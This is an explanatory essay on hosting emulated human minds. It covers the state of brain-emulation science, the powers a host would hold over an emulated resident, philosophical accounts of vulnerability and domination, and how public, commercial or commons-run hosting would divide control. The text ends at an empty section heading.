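# Publicly provided compute for running emulated minds

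## What a brain emulation is and what its host can do to it

A brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has made one of a human being. If somebody did, and the result were a person, that person would exist only while a computer kept running the model. Whoever controls the computer is the emulation's host, and the emulated person is the host's resident. The host might be a company that charges for the service, or it might be a public body. Governments in the United States and Europe already pay for large computing facilities and allot time on them to researchers. What any host could do to a resident depends on how an emulation works.

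### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

The idea of brain emulation is to "take a particular brain, scan its structure in detail at some resolution", write software with essentially the same internal causal structure, and run it on suitable hardware. Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave this definition in 2014, and *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) quotes it.

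Scanning destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the dead tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The product is a wiring diagram, or connectome. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that a connectome gives the number of connections between two neurons but omits how strong they are, how long a signal takes to cross them and how each neuron behaves electrically. Researchers therefore also want recordings of the brain's activity from when it was alive.

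Modelling represents each neuron as a set of equations with adjustable numbers, such as how fast the neuron recovers after firing. Researchers tune the numbers until the artificial neuron fires as the real one did. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word emulation for a model that behaves like the original because the same causes are at work inside it, and calls a model that only gets the behaviour right a simulation. Its example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the language model would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would either recall the event or report that it couldn't.

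Running an emulation has no fixed end point. The computer repeatedly works out the state of every neuron from its state a moment earlier, and any thinking happens during this process. A saved copy on a disk holds everything needed to carry on, but nothing happens in it. A person who wants to live another forty years needs forty years of running time. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons expects the equipment for a human brain to take up a large data centre. According to the blog post *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a real upload of a fly should also run indefinitely and respond to new situations as the original would.

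Running the model should also change it, because people learn and learning alters the connections between neurons. After a year, the resident is no longer the person the technicians scanned. The only full record of who they have become is the model's current state, which is stored in the host's memory chips.

### Where the science stands at the end of 2026

The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and researchers published its wiring diagram in 1986. Models that connect its neurons to a simulated body now reproduce some basic behaviours, but the best recordings capture only about half of the worm's neurons, for a few minutes, while the worm is held still.

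A consortium completed the connectome of an adult fruit fly brain in October 2024, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million connections. Shiu and colleagues built a working model of it the same year by giving every neuron identical properties. When they switched on the sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the feeding circuits much as it does in real flies. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated fly body, and its chief executive announced: "We've uploaded a fruit fly." *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* replied that the brain model only chose among a few commands, such as "forward" or "groom", which triggered movements already built into the body's controllers. It argued that a few lines of ordinary code would have made much the same video. The company's own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), lists learning, hormonal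 changes and internal states such as hunger as largely missing. In September hobbyists had a newer fly connectome "playing" the video game Beat Saber, and Mineault again explained that nobody had uploaded a fly. The system had been trained on one track and couldn't play others.

No one has emulated a mouse or human brain. The largest piece of mouse brain densely reconstructed so far is a cubic millimetre with about 120,000 of the brain's some 70 million neurons. The closest thing to a human emulation is a 2024 project at Fudan University in China, which simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors. Schons calls even this basic. The team guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one of its own members and gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth as many connections as a real one has. The model ran at 1/120th of natural speed.

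The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes another project, which plans to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and notes doubts about its feasibility. Training a model to match data might yield only a simulation, in the sense above. Schons's guess, which he labels optimistic, is that the first human emulation will arrive by the late 2040s, with an error of 20 to 50 years, and cost tens of billions of dollars. He also expects early emulations to blend data from many brains. Such a blend would not model any particular person, so it would not meet the definition used here.

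What counts as an emulation is also disputed. Schons lists neuroplasticity, the rewiring that comes with activity, among the things any emulation must include, and no existing model includes everything on his list. A model with fixed connections might still think, at least for a while, but it would form no lasting memories and would not recognize someone it had met the day before. Schons's stricter standard therefore seems right for a question about people who go on living inside a computer.

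### Whether an emulation would be a person

Everything about the treatment of residents rests on the assumption that a faithful emulation would be a person, with its own experiences and interests. Chomanski quotes an argument for this by Tyler Bancroft. Neuroscientists generally hold that the brain produces consciousness. The brain works through cells, which are physical systems that mathematics can describe to any precision. A computer can solve those equations, so we have to take seriously the possibility that the computed brain is conscious too.

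The last step is the weak point, because a simulation can lack properties of the thing it simulates, just as a simulated storm makes nothing wet. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum raises a version of this worry, suggesting that consciousness might arise from the way neurons convert information between electrical and chemical form, and that the biological hardware might be essential to it. On a mild reading, emulators would only have to copy the brain in much finer detail, below the level of whole neurons. On a stronger reading, no software could produce consciousness, and erasing an emulation would harm nobody inside it.

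No experiment settles whether an emulation is conscious. Asking it wouldn't help, because it behaves as the original did and so would say it was conscious whether or not it was. Chomanski treats success as likely enough to deserve serious ethical thought. The claims about residents that follow are also conditional on success.

### The host's powers

Sandberg wrote in 2014 that the software and data that make up an emulation could be "erased or changed by anybody with access to the system". That includes the owner of the machines, a night-shift engineer and a thief with a stolen password. Nobody has done any of this to an emulated person, so the cases below are hypothetical. But every day, people who run data centres stop, suspend, throttle, duplicate and patch programs, inspect their memory and cut them off from the network.

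If a hosting company goes bankrupt and a liquidator wipes its machines, the residents notice nothing, because they are no longer running. Whether anyone can reverse this depends on backups. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg imagined an emulation that dies and returns from a backup without the memories made since, and thought such "partial deaths" might not be as bad as the ordinary kind. A resident who is backed up every night would lose a day at most. Without a backup the loss is final, because the scan destroyed the original brain. Even if somebody had kept the raw images (at least two billion terabytes for a human brain before compression, by Zanichelli and colleagues' figures), rebuilding from them would restore the person only as they were at the scan, without the years lived since.

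Pausing is gentler. The host halts the model and keeps the data, say for three weeks during a power shortage. The resident feels no gap and finds out from a clock or unanswered messages, provided that the host lets the resident see an accurate clock. Restarting is easy, but the resident has lost three weeks and missed any funeral or court deadline in that time. Nothing about a pause limits how long it lasts, and for the family, one that never ends is hard to tell from a death.

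A host could also run a resident slowly, perhaps on a cheap tariff. At the Fudan model's speed, a resident who took ten seconds to answer a question would keep the caller waiting twenty minutes, and one year of the resident's life would take 120 years. A resident in a simulated room that slowed down equally would notice nothing wrong without a view of the outside world. The host can restore the speed but, as with a pause, cannot restore the lost calendar time. Gizmodo reported that Sandberg's worries include whether emulations should have a right to live in real time so that they can take part in the rest of society.

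Sandberg singled out copying as the power a host could use undetected. A host could duplicate a resident and set the duplicate to work on another machine for a paying client, and the original would have no way of knowing. The duplicate would remember the same childhood and the same agreement with the host, and might believe it was the original. This would be very hard to put right, because deleting the duplicate kills someone if emulations are people, and the host can never quite prove that it kept no others. *Can software suffer?* (2014), a summary of Sandberg's article, includes among his open questions what happens when somebody "kills" one version and leaves others running.

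A host can alter a resident crudely, by restoring an earlier saved copy, or subtly, by editing the current one. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, whom Chomanski quotes, describe the manager of a simulated world as having "godlike powers", including the power to go back to a save point. If a resident discovers something on Tuesday and complains, the host can load Monday's copy, which erases the complaint and the memory of making it. This requires no neuroscience. The resident could learn of the reset only from outside, for instance from a friend who had received a message on Tuesday. The host can undo the reset only if it saved Tuesday's state, and restoring that state erases whatever the resident has lived through since the reset. A subtle edit might make a resident more trusting or less inclined to leave, but nobody currently knows which of the many billions of numbers to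 change. If someone learned how, the resident would have to judge the change using the faculties it had altered.

Reading an emulation's thoughts would face a similar obstacle, but reading its words would not, because it speaks and hears through an interface that turns neural activity into language and sound into neural activity. A host can log every conversation there and pass the log to an insurer or the police. A more disturbing method is to copy the emulation, question the copy for as long as it takes, and delete it. The original would not notice, and nobody can make the host forget what it has learned.

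The same interface lets a host isolate a resident. In the virtual fly, Eon Systems chose which events in the simulated world reached which sensory neurons, and updated the link between brain and body every 15 milliseconds. A human emulation would need a similar link, and whoever ran it could block messages from the resident's lawyer or sister. The resident would notice if messages stopped, but forged replies in the sister's style would be harder to spot. Restoring contact would be simple, but the resident might then have to sort months of false conversations from real ones.

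### Landlords and ventilators

People already depend on buildings they don't own and machines they don't control, but a host has more power over an emulated resident than a landlord has over a tenant. A landlord can refuse repairs, snoop through a tenant's papers or change the locks. The tenant usually finds out, though, and can leave with body and memory intact and call a lawyer. A resident evicted with no other host ready is paused at best, and can't seek help.

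A ventilated patient is a closer comparison, because switching off the machine kills the patient. Heavy sedation is also something like pausing an emulation, and the patient may be just as unaware of it. But the ventilator doesn't contain the patient's mind, so the hospital can't copy the patient or restore last Monday's version. A wrongful death on a ward also leaves witnesses and a body that another doctor can examine, whereas a deleted resident might leave only logs that the host can edit. However, a resident, unlike a dead patient, could be restored from a backup held by someone else.

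Most patients on a ventilator hope to come off it. Chomanski makes a similar point about air passengers, who choose to trust a pilot with their lives for a few hours, and he finds small children a closer match for emulations. But children grow up, while an emulated adult could have a full adult mind and remain that dependent on its host for as long as it existed.

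## When dependence on a host becomes dangerous

Depending on somebody is not dangerous in itself. Infants depend on their parents and city dwellers depend on a water company, and most of them come to no harm. Philosophers who have tried to say when dependence becomes bad were mostly thinking about slaves, workers and children, but much of what they say also applies to a resident and a host.

### Degrees of vulnerability

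Villagers who live beside a volcano are in danger, though nobody has power over them. Vrousalis (2013), in *Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination*, calls this absolute vulnerability and contrasts it with relational vulnerability, which involves another person's power. He imagines people stuck in a deep pit, where mudslides hit those at the bottom hardest. This is only bad luck until somebody higher up has a rope and could easily throw it down. Then whether the people below get hurt depends on that person's willingness to throw it. Residents are absolutely vulnerable to a flood in the data centre, and relationally vulnerable to their host, who is like the person with the rope.

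Vrousalis gives three conditions that together make one person relationally vulnerable to another. The first person needs something to flourish, only the second can provide it, and the second has discretion to withhold it, meaning they don't have to justify doing so to anyone. If the authorities enforce someone's ownership of the only well in a dry village, the owner has this power over everyone without water of their own.

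Chomanski calls a person who fully meets all three conditions extremely vulnerable, but treats each condition as a matter of degree. A person is less vulnerable when what the supplier provides is less important, when more independent suppliers can provide it, and when rules limit the supplier's freedom to refuse.

Nobody can do much to make compute less important to an emulation. A villager who loses access to the well can last a few days, while a resident who loses access to compute stops running at once. People can reduce the damage from an interruption, for instance by leaving nightly backups with a trusted third party. A host also supplies things that matter less than running time, such as a finely rendered garden, which a resident could do without.

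Having several possible hosts protects a resident less if the hosts are likely to refuse together. Suppose a resident has five possible hosts and each would turn the resident away one time in ten. If they decide independently, all five refuse only once in 100,000 cases. If all five need a licence from the same official, and that official refuses one time in ten, the resident has nowhere to go one time in ten. Chomanski adds in a note that a link between suppliers can help if they are rivals, because one may be keener to take a customer the other has rejected. A resident can also move only if the old host hands over the current state of the model and the new host can run it.

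A contract does not limit a host's discretion if it lets the host end the service at any time and for any reason. Requiring three months' notice, a stated reason and a court's approval limits that discretion a good deal, as long as somebody tells the court when the host ignores the contract.

These conditions all concern withholding, so they fit pausing and deletion well but secret copying badly, because a host can copy a resident without withholding anything from the original. Chomanski presents the conditions as a full definition, but Vrousalis offers them only as "one set of sufficient conditions", which leaves room for other kinds of power. Robert Goodin, a political theorist with a similar account of vulnerability, holds that exploitation requires discretion. Vrousalis disagrees, because somebody might force one person to exploit another. For example, a host's creditors might order it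 to put its residents to work. So a host with no freedom of its own can still be dangerous, and its residents would want to know who gives it orders.

### The genie's offer

Chomanski uses a series of imaginary cases to address a separate question, whether anyone may create a mind this dependent. In one, a genie visits Balthasar, whose world has many frozen embryos that will probably never develop. The genie offers to turn one of them into a child with a good chance of a decent life. But the child's body will contain a device, controlled only by Balthasar, that can change the child's moods, intelligence and personality, or kill the child instantly. The device never fails, and nobody can destroy it. If Balthasar declines, the embryo loses its chance of a life.

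In the first version, everybody in Balthasar's world always does what justice requires. Chomanski thinks it is permissible for the genie to make the offer and for Balthasar to accept it. Nobody would need to vet or monitor Balthasar, because there is no risk of him abusing the device. In the second version, people are thoroughly selfish and often enjoy making others suffer. Both making and accepting the offer would be wrong there. Inspectors wouldn't help, since they would be as cruel as Balthasar.

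The third version is the real world, where most people are mainly self-interested, some are saints and some are sadists. A real Balthasar wouldn't go out of his way to hurt the child, but he might use the device when the child's interests clashed with his own, or do harm through ignorance. Chomanski leaves the verdict on this case open. The device and the child's dependence are the same in all three worlds, so the verdict changes only because people in each world would use the power differently. Chomanski concludes that whether scientists may create emulations likewise depends largely on how others can be expected to use power over the vulnerable.

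Chomanski also separates Balthasar's choice, which is a matter of individual morality, from the genie's, which is about whether to set up a system that gives anybody so much power. The genie's choice is closer to the one legislators would face over hosting. Chomanski considers whether they could license the people who create emulations, monitor them, and punish those who abuse their power. He doubts all three measures because ordinary people would issue the licences and carry out the inspections. If ordinary people can't be trusted with power over emulations, these officials can't simply be trusted either. They might favour their friends or not understand what they were inspecting.

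Chomanski's evidence for this is uneven. He cites studies in which mandatory reporting and child protection investigations had no measurable effect on children's wellbeing. That is discouraging, but it doesn't show that children would be as well off if nobody could investigate at all. Some of his sources are harshly critical of the review boards that approve research on human subjects, while others mainly find that nobody has agreed how to measure whether the boards work. His argument from human nature is stronger, but it has a limit. Two fallible people can check each other if they don't want the same thing. A host might earn money by copying a resident, while an inspector on a fixed salary would gain nothing from it. The inspector is no more virtuous than the host, but has less reason to do this particular wrong unless the host offers a bribe. Chomanski's own preferred remedy, competition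 between private protection agencies, also relies on setting imperfect people's interests against each other.

### Friends, pilots and consent

Chomanski says vulnerability is bad for adults. That would imply that falling in love, confiding in friends and boarding aircraft that strangers fly are bad too, since they all make people vulnerable to each other. He replies that people rarely need a friend or lover to stay alive, and that passengers, who do need the pilot, chose to fly. But nobody can ask an emulation's permission before creating it.

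The comparison with a passenger who depends on a pilot fits some emulations better than others. A sixty-year-old who volunteers for scanning has consented as a passenger does, if the emulation is the same person. Chomanski grants in a note that such people could arrange protection for their emulated lives in advance. But a pilot usually shares the passengers' danger, whereas a host can delete a resident without risk to itself. A passenger can also choose not to fly again, while a volunteer scanned at sixty may bitterly regret it thirty years later. If there is no way out by then, the original consent may do very little to justify the arrangement.

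In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) give another reason to doubt that consent is enough. Somebody could design a digital mind to agree, or an unusually compliant person could copy themselves until employers had an enormous underclass that had consented to everything. The treatment of those copies could still be terrible.

Vrousalis observes that vulnerability in affection and love tends to be reciprocal over the course of a life, so friends could hurt each other about as badly. Chomanski doesn't use this feature of friendship in his reply. Economic vulnerability, on Vrousalis's account, never runs both ways. A resident who pays the host has some leverage, but a host with ten thousand residents can do without one of them, while that resident could lose everything.

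### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit would say that the child has grounds for complaint even in Chomanski's just world, where Balthasar will never misuse the device. Pettit has led the modern revival of republicanism, a tradition of thought about freedom that goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party. Its central example is a slave who remains a slave even though his kind master lets him do whatever he likes. In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, Pettit explained the Roman idea of freedom as being free of a "boss".

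In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) defines interfering with somebody's choice as removing an option, replacing it (by attaching a penalty to it, for example), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. Dominating somebody means having the power to interfere at will, or more or less at will, even if one never uses that power. Pettit's example is an employer who could fire people for their political opinions but lets them speak as they wish at election time, so that they speak freely only with the employer's permission.

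A republican would be satisfied by an outside check on the host. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017), a critical study of Pettit's theory, illustrates this with open doors that a doorkeeper could shut at any moment. Anyone who walks through does so by the doorkeeper's permission, even if the doorkeeper has sincere moral objections to shutting doors, because the doorkeeper could stop caring about them. Not all interference is domination, though. If you give a friend the key to your drinks cabinet and make them promise to return it only with a day's notice, your friend restricts you on your own terms. A resident might do the same by instructing the host to wait a month before acting on any request for deletion.

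A host that has never harmed a resident and would be horrified at the suggestion still dominates its residents if nothing outside it prevents it from harming them. Residents needn't know this for it to be true. Pettit says that people can learn only afterwards that they were in another's power, and that they were not fully free during that time. The party with the power does have to know about it. So on Pettit's view a host would have the power to delete a resident, since any technician would know how to delete a file, but it would not have the power to edit a resident's mind subtly until somebody worked out how.

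Pettit wants people to have enough security to look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, which doesn't require perfect protection. Trivial penalties don't matter, and social pressure is sometimes enough to restrain the powerful without any law. For a resident, enough security might mean being able to criticise the host publicly without good reason to fear that it will stop running them.

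Writers on domination disagree about whether power alone is enough for it. Vrousalis says that, as any parent or lover knows, power over another person isn't domination unless someone disrespectfully takes advantage of it. By that standard, a kind host may be innocent. But children grow up and lovers are vulnerable to each other, while an emulated mind's dependence on its host may be permanent and one-sided.

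Simpson instead objects that Pettit's standard is impossible to meet. He imagines a slave whose three masters can interfere with him only if at least two of them act together. Even if all three are benevolent, he argues, the slave can do as he wants only with their joint permission, because two of them could change their minds. By the same reasoning, nobody who lives near other people would ever be free, because their neighbours could always combine against them. The state protects people from their neighbours, but citizens then need enough power to control the state, and they could use that power against an individual.

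Lovett and Pettit contested this in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, and Pettit has since sharpened their reply, which is that an agent who can interfere with you now is different from the possibility that such an agent might come to exist. Hostile strangers don't dominate you if they don't know they would support each other, but a café full of racists does if each of them knows the others would back him up. This seems right about strangers, but it is less reassuring for a resident whose host has six engineers who have worked together for years and know quite well what they could get away with.

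### Whether only the odds matter

A simpler objection to the republicans is that people should care about harm and its likelihood, and that a power nobody will use is nothing to worry about. The philosopher Ian Carter thinks that the slave of a kind master is less free than other people because a slave is more likely to face interference. Goldwater (2020), in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, reports this view and a similar one from Goodin and Frank Jackson, who imagine wanting to paint their house white in a city that forbids it. They are less free well before a constable knocks at the door, so freedom can't depend only on actual interference. But the mere possibility of a constable turning up seems too little to be afraid of. They conclude that freedom is "the absence of any probable external impediments to action".

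Pettit accepts that the probability of harm matters and that people will worry more as it rises. But he claims that somebody in another's power has two grounds for complaint, the chance of harm and the power itself, and that the power remains a ground for complaint however small the chance of harm becomes.

The two views disagree about a host with sound finances, kindly managers and no outside supervision. If only the odds of harm matter, a resident could reasonably settle there. For Pettit, the resident is in the position of a well-treated slave. The views also disagree about when protection is worth a sacrifice. Suppose that an inspector would use up a tenth of each resident's running time and slightly reduce an already tiny risk. Someone who cares only about the odds would rather keep the running time. They might even think the inspector increased the risk, since anyone with full access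 to the machines could copy a resident. A republican would still want somebody to be able to restrain the host, and would want somebody to be able to restrain the inspector too.

In practice, a low chance of abuse is a poor reason to trust an unsupervised host, because small risks add up over a long life. If a host had a one per cent chance each year of doing something terrible to a given resident, the chance over forty years would be about one in three. Forty years is also long enough for well-meaning managers to retire and sell the company. Nobody knows the real risk, because no host has ever had a human resident, and even decades of hosting with a clean record would be weak evidence that no secret copying had taken place. It is much easier to find out what a host has the power to do, and who could prevent it, than how likely the host is to do it.

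Goldwater takes a third position. He argues that being a slave already means suffering interference, however gentle the master, so there is no need to appeal to what might happen. He compares this to a prisoner who sits still all day and never touches the walls of the cell, though they interfere with him the whole time. This suggests that a company that refuses to release a resident's data interferes with that resident from the day it adopts the policy, even if the resident never asks to leave. The argument is less helpful for judging a company that lets everybody leave but could delete them first.

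### Two questions for any host

The disagreement about kind hosts doesn't need to be resolved, because anyone who worries about the odds of harm, the host's power or being unable to leave has reason to ask the same two questions.

Dependence on a host becomes dangerous when a resident can't move to another host without loss. Chomanski objects to a single protective institution because emulations would lack "meaningful exit options" if it failed them. For a resident to leave, another host must be willing and able to run them, and the old host must hand over their complete current state, including whatever they have learned since the scan. A paused resident can't ask for a transfer, so somebody outside must have the right to ask on their behalf. The old host must also delete what it keeps, or one version of the person will still be there after another has left.

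Some philosophers would say that the version at the new host is only a copy, and so that no resident can actually leave. Bostrom and Shulman think that moving a mind from one computer to another can satisfy its interest in survival, and need not be objectionable if the mind consents. Anyone who volunteers for emulation has presumably accepted a similar view, since the scan moves them from a brain to a computer.

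**Who can stop the host?** A good answer names someone outside the host who would find out about an abuse, could step in, and would do so before the damage became permanent. Abuse is hard to detect because all of it can take place inside a single machine. Bostrom and Shulman want something like child protection services for digital minds, with the power to look inside privately owned computers. To protect privacy, they suggest that the inspector could be a digital mind that reports any crime and then forgets everything else it saw. Chomanski's doubts about child protection services apply here too, and whoever runs the inspector would also need oversight.

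A resident needs both the right to leave a host and an inspector who can punish the host's crimes. The right to leave doesn't help a resident whose host deletes them overnight, and an inspector who punishes only crimes can't help a resident whose host is cold and expensive but acts within the law. The two protections also have to be independent of each other. If one ministry runs the machines, appoints the inspectors and licenses every other host, a resident who falls out with it has nobody to complain to and nowhere to go.

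## What makes hosting public

The most obvious kind of public host is a ministry that runs residents on its own machines. A government could also own a data centre and hire a company to run it, pay residents' bills at a commercial host, or leave the machines and the costs to private companies and decide only who gets a place. People might reasonably call any of these public hosting, but they differ for residents because each gives a different party the power to end the service.

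### Owning, operating, paying and allotting

A public body can own the hardware, operate it, pay for it, or decide who may use it, and it can do any of these without the others. Existing services divide these roles in different ways. In a privately run prison, a company employs the guards, the state pays the company, and the courts decide who goes in. The state often owns the building, though some prison companies own theirs. A city owns and runs its municipal power company, but households pay for the electricity, and almost any household in the area can get a connection. When a state gives families vouchers for private schools, it pays some or all of the fees and decides which families qualify, while the school owns its building, hires its teachers and, under many schemes, picks its pupils.

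Writers on public computing use the word "public" just as loosely. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the public role is largely to subsidize access to computing power that private industry mostly holds. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) deals more with how to divide public compute fairly between users and how to check that researchers use their share for the stated purpose. Such checks would be alarming if the user were a resident, because residents use their compute to think. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) calls for public money, universal access, and hosting by institutions accountable to the public. It counts universities and nonprofits among these, so a public host need not be part of the government.

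The operator has the most direct power over a resident. The economist Robin Hanson points out in *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?* that people with direct access to the computers could end the copies running there and read the surface of their minds. An owner who doesn't operate the machines has to give the operator an order or take the machines back. Whoever allots the places can cancel one, but the operator has to carry out the decision.

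A resident whose state funding stopped would probably stop running soon afterwards, even though paying the bills seems to give the least power of any role in hosting. The operator might wait a while for its money, and another payer might step in, but hardly anyone could afford to. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, an online memo, estimates that running one human emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. The memo's author used the chatbot Claude extensively for such estimates, and nobody has a human emulation to test them on. But even a hundredth of the lower figure would come to about $1.75 million a year.

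The table applies the everyday examples to hosting, and adds a commercial host and a commons, in which the residents own the machines together.

| Arrangement | Owner | Operator | Payer | Who allots places | Who could switch a resident off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government data centre | State | State | State | State | The state |
| Contracted host (like a privately run prison) | State | Company | State | State | The company directly; the state by an order or by ending the contract |
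| City host (like a municipal power company) | City | City | Residents | City, which takes nearly all local applicants | The city, for instance over an unpaid bill |
| Voucher host (like a private school) | Company | Company | State | State grants vouchers; company admits residents | The company directly; the state by withdrawing the voucher |
| Commercial host | Company | Company | Residents | Company | The company |
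| Commons | Residents jointly | Staff they hire | Residents | Residents | The staff directly; the residents by a vote |

The table leaves out powers that every government has over the hosts on its territory, such as seizing the machines or cutting off the electricity. Even residents of a purely commercial host are therefore subject to state power.

Real programmes don't always fit one row. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) reports that the American research programme combines government supercomputers with cloud credits donated by companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia. One agency might admit two residents to such a programme on identical terms, but a government laboratory could switch off one and Microsoft the other.

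If a state hires a company to host residents and can fire it, the state has a way to stop the company from copying them, provided it finds out. But the residents could also lose everything because of a contract dispute that has nothing to do with them.

### State property and common property

People often confuse a commons with state property. In *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources* (1992), Schlager and Ostrom criticized scholars for using the term "common-property resource" for things a government owned, things nobody owned and things a community of users owned. They instead treated ownership as a bundle of rights that different people can hold. An authorized user may enter and take a share of the resource. A claimant also has a say in managing it, a proprietor can also decide who else gets in, and a full owner can also sell.

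In hosting, a resident with only an authorized user's rights could run on the machine but would have no say in whether everyone slows down during a power shortage. Residents with a proprietor's rights could decide that together, along with whether to admit new residents. It might be better for them not to have full ownership, because a right to sell the machines would let a majority sell them for profit and leave the rest with nowhere to run.

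*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) defines a commons in AI as a pooled resource controlled by "a defined community under self-given rules", rather than by private owners or state command. It finds that the American and European public compute programmes fall short of this definition. In the American programme, for example, administrators rather than the researchers who use the machines decide who is eligible and how much compute each user gets.

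Even if the residents of a state data centre can vote, they would have little say in how a democracy runs it. If 2,000 residents live in a country with 50 million voters, they have 0.004 per cent of the vote, and the other voters would mostly be thinking about their own electricity bills. Chomanski doubts that voters would find out how well a government was protecting emulations, since most of them know little about politics as it is. In a commons, the 2,000 would make the rules themselves, though 1,200 of them could still vote to run the other 800 at half speed.

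A commons doesn't have to own its machines. The political scientist McKean defines common-property regimes as arrangements for the shared use, management "and sometimes ownership" of resources. A state could therefore buy the hardware and lease it to a residents' association, which would set the rules until the lease ran out. *Property Systems and Rights in Natural Resources* (2024) finds that actual property systems usually combine private, common and public rights, so this arrangement would not be unusual. The residents would need to check the lease, especially whether it lets the state refuse to renew.

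### Used up like a fishery, locked like a club

Economists sort goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether people can be kept out. Nagar and Eaves explain that a public good is one that nobody can be kept from enjoying and that one person can use without reducing anybody else's use. Scientific knowledge is an example. A fishery is a common-pool resource, because every fish one boat catches is gone for the others and it is hard to keep boats away. A private club can turn people away, but one more member usually makes little difference to the rest.

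Economists would class hosting capacity as a private good, like food and clothing, because one resident's use leaves less for others and a host can keep people out. The memo on emulation costs estimates that each emulation needs 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a chip common in AI data centres. A facility with 100,000 of them would hold between two and ten residents. When it was full, a newcomer would have to wait, or the others would have to slow down. The host could also easily lock anyone out by cancelling a password. Public hosting would therefore not supply a public good in the economists' sense, but that is no argument against it, since many governments supply housing, which is also a private good.

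What makes hosting public affects how much anyone can learn from Elinor Ostrom, the political scientist who won a Nobel prize in economics for her work on commons. In 1968 Garrett Hardin argued that herders who share a pasture will keep adding animals until they ruin it, and private ownership or state control seemed the only ways to prevent this. Ostrom replied that Hardin had described a pasture with no rules. She documented irrigation systems, fisheries and forests whose users made their own rules, some of which had lasted for centuries.

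Most of those users were trying to stop each other from taking too much. Residents would have that problem too, but somebody could also lock them out altogether. Fishers who fall out with the official who keeps their records still have their boats and the sea, while residents who fall out with the only administrator who has the passwords have nothing. Garrido-Merchán thinks a commons is harder to sustain for compute than for anything else AI depends on, because compute is so easy to meter and deny. Fishers can also watch one another's boats, whereas residents can't look inside the machine that runs them unless somebody gives them access. Ostrom's research is good evidence that people can share something scarce without a boss. It offers much less evidence about how they could keep hold of something that one technician can switch off, so her principles would need additions before anyone used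 them to design a host.

The category a good belongs to can also change. *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (2022) argues that whether people can be kept out depends on technology and rules as well as on the good itself. Suppose a law gave every emulation a right to run and forbade public hosts to turn anyone away. Keeping people out would still be technically easy, but it would be illegal, and hosting would become much more like a fishery. Unlike the users of a fishery, though, residents could be copied. If a hundred residents shared a machine equally and one of them made a hundred copies of itself, everybody would run at half speed, and the copier and its copies would hold 101 of the 200 votes. The members would have to settle who counts as one before they could decide much else. Ostrom's work is more helpful here, since the commons that lasted regularly had clear rules about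 who belonged.

### A public option or a public monopoly

A public option is a public supplier that people can choose instead of a private one. *An Alternative to Regulation* (2023), which argues for AI models that public bodies fund and govern, suggests a public option for language models, comparable to one for banking. A public monopoly is the only supplier, usually because the law forbids others. A national health service is not a monopoly if patients can still pay a private doctor.

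A public option gives residents one more host to move to, while a public monopoly leaves them with only one host. But a public option helps only if it has room for newcomers and doesn't rent its machines from the same cloud company as the other hosts. A public host could also become a monopoly without a law making it one. If it were free and its competitors charged $20,000 an hour, those competitors would soon lose all their customers.

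Under a public monopoly, an inspector would have only one set of machines to check, and no competitor could undercut the public host by secretly selling copies of its residents. But the system would then depend on the inspector's independence.

A monopoly in one country also doesn't necessarily trap its residents if they can move abroad. Chomanski suggests letting emulations choose their citizenship at will, so that states would compete for their taxes by treating them well. He assumes that emulations could earn an income. The memo on emulation costs estimates that an emulation's thinking would cost tens to hundreds of times more than a living human's, which makes that assumption look doubtful. At those prices, states might try to send emulations elsewhere instead of attracting them.

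### The literature on public hosting

There seems to be no published proposal to house emulations on public machines. The case for it has to be built from arguments about related subjects, and their authors might not agree with the result.

Sandberg proposed in 2014 that emulated people should own the hardware they run on or have legal protection for it, because it is "in a sense their physical bodies". He also suggested encrypting the simulation and using tamper-resistant machines. Hardware owned by its resident would be private property, and very few residents could afford their own at the estimated prices. Chomanski prefers competing protectors to a single central institution, so he is closer to a critic of public monopoly than to a supporter of public hosting. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* describes Hanson's book as imagining a commercial future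 in which the remaining biological humans live on their investments in "upload corporations".

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers giving digital people the right to own property, make contracts and sue humans. It also suggests a right to leave certain conditions permanently, so nobody could reload a saved copy that had objected to being reloaded. These rights would apply to both public and private hosts. The paper warns that some rights could make it easier for digital people to take over by giving them more legitimate power.

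The literature on public AI covers public machines in more detail, but mainly as a service for ordinary users. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) proposes public utilities for running AI models, which could enforce fair access and limits on energy use when supplies are short. An energy limit might make a chatbot's users wait for an answer, but it might slow down or pause a resident. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that public compute for large numbers of AI scientists might merely subsidise private companies, which would keep the rights to the discoveries. A state that paid a company to host residents could make a similar mistake if it let the company keep control of the residents' files.

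*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends public facilities for running AI models, with open standards and "portable workloads", meaning programs that users can move to other machines. Portability lets a software developer switch suppliers, but a resident would need it to leave a host at all.

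## What the American and European compute programmes own, buy and allot

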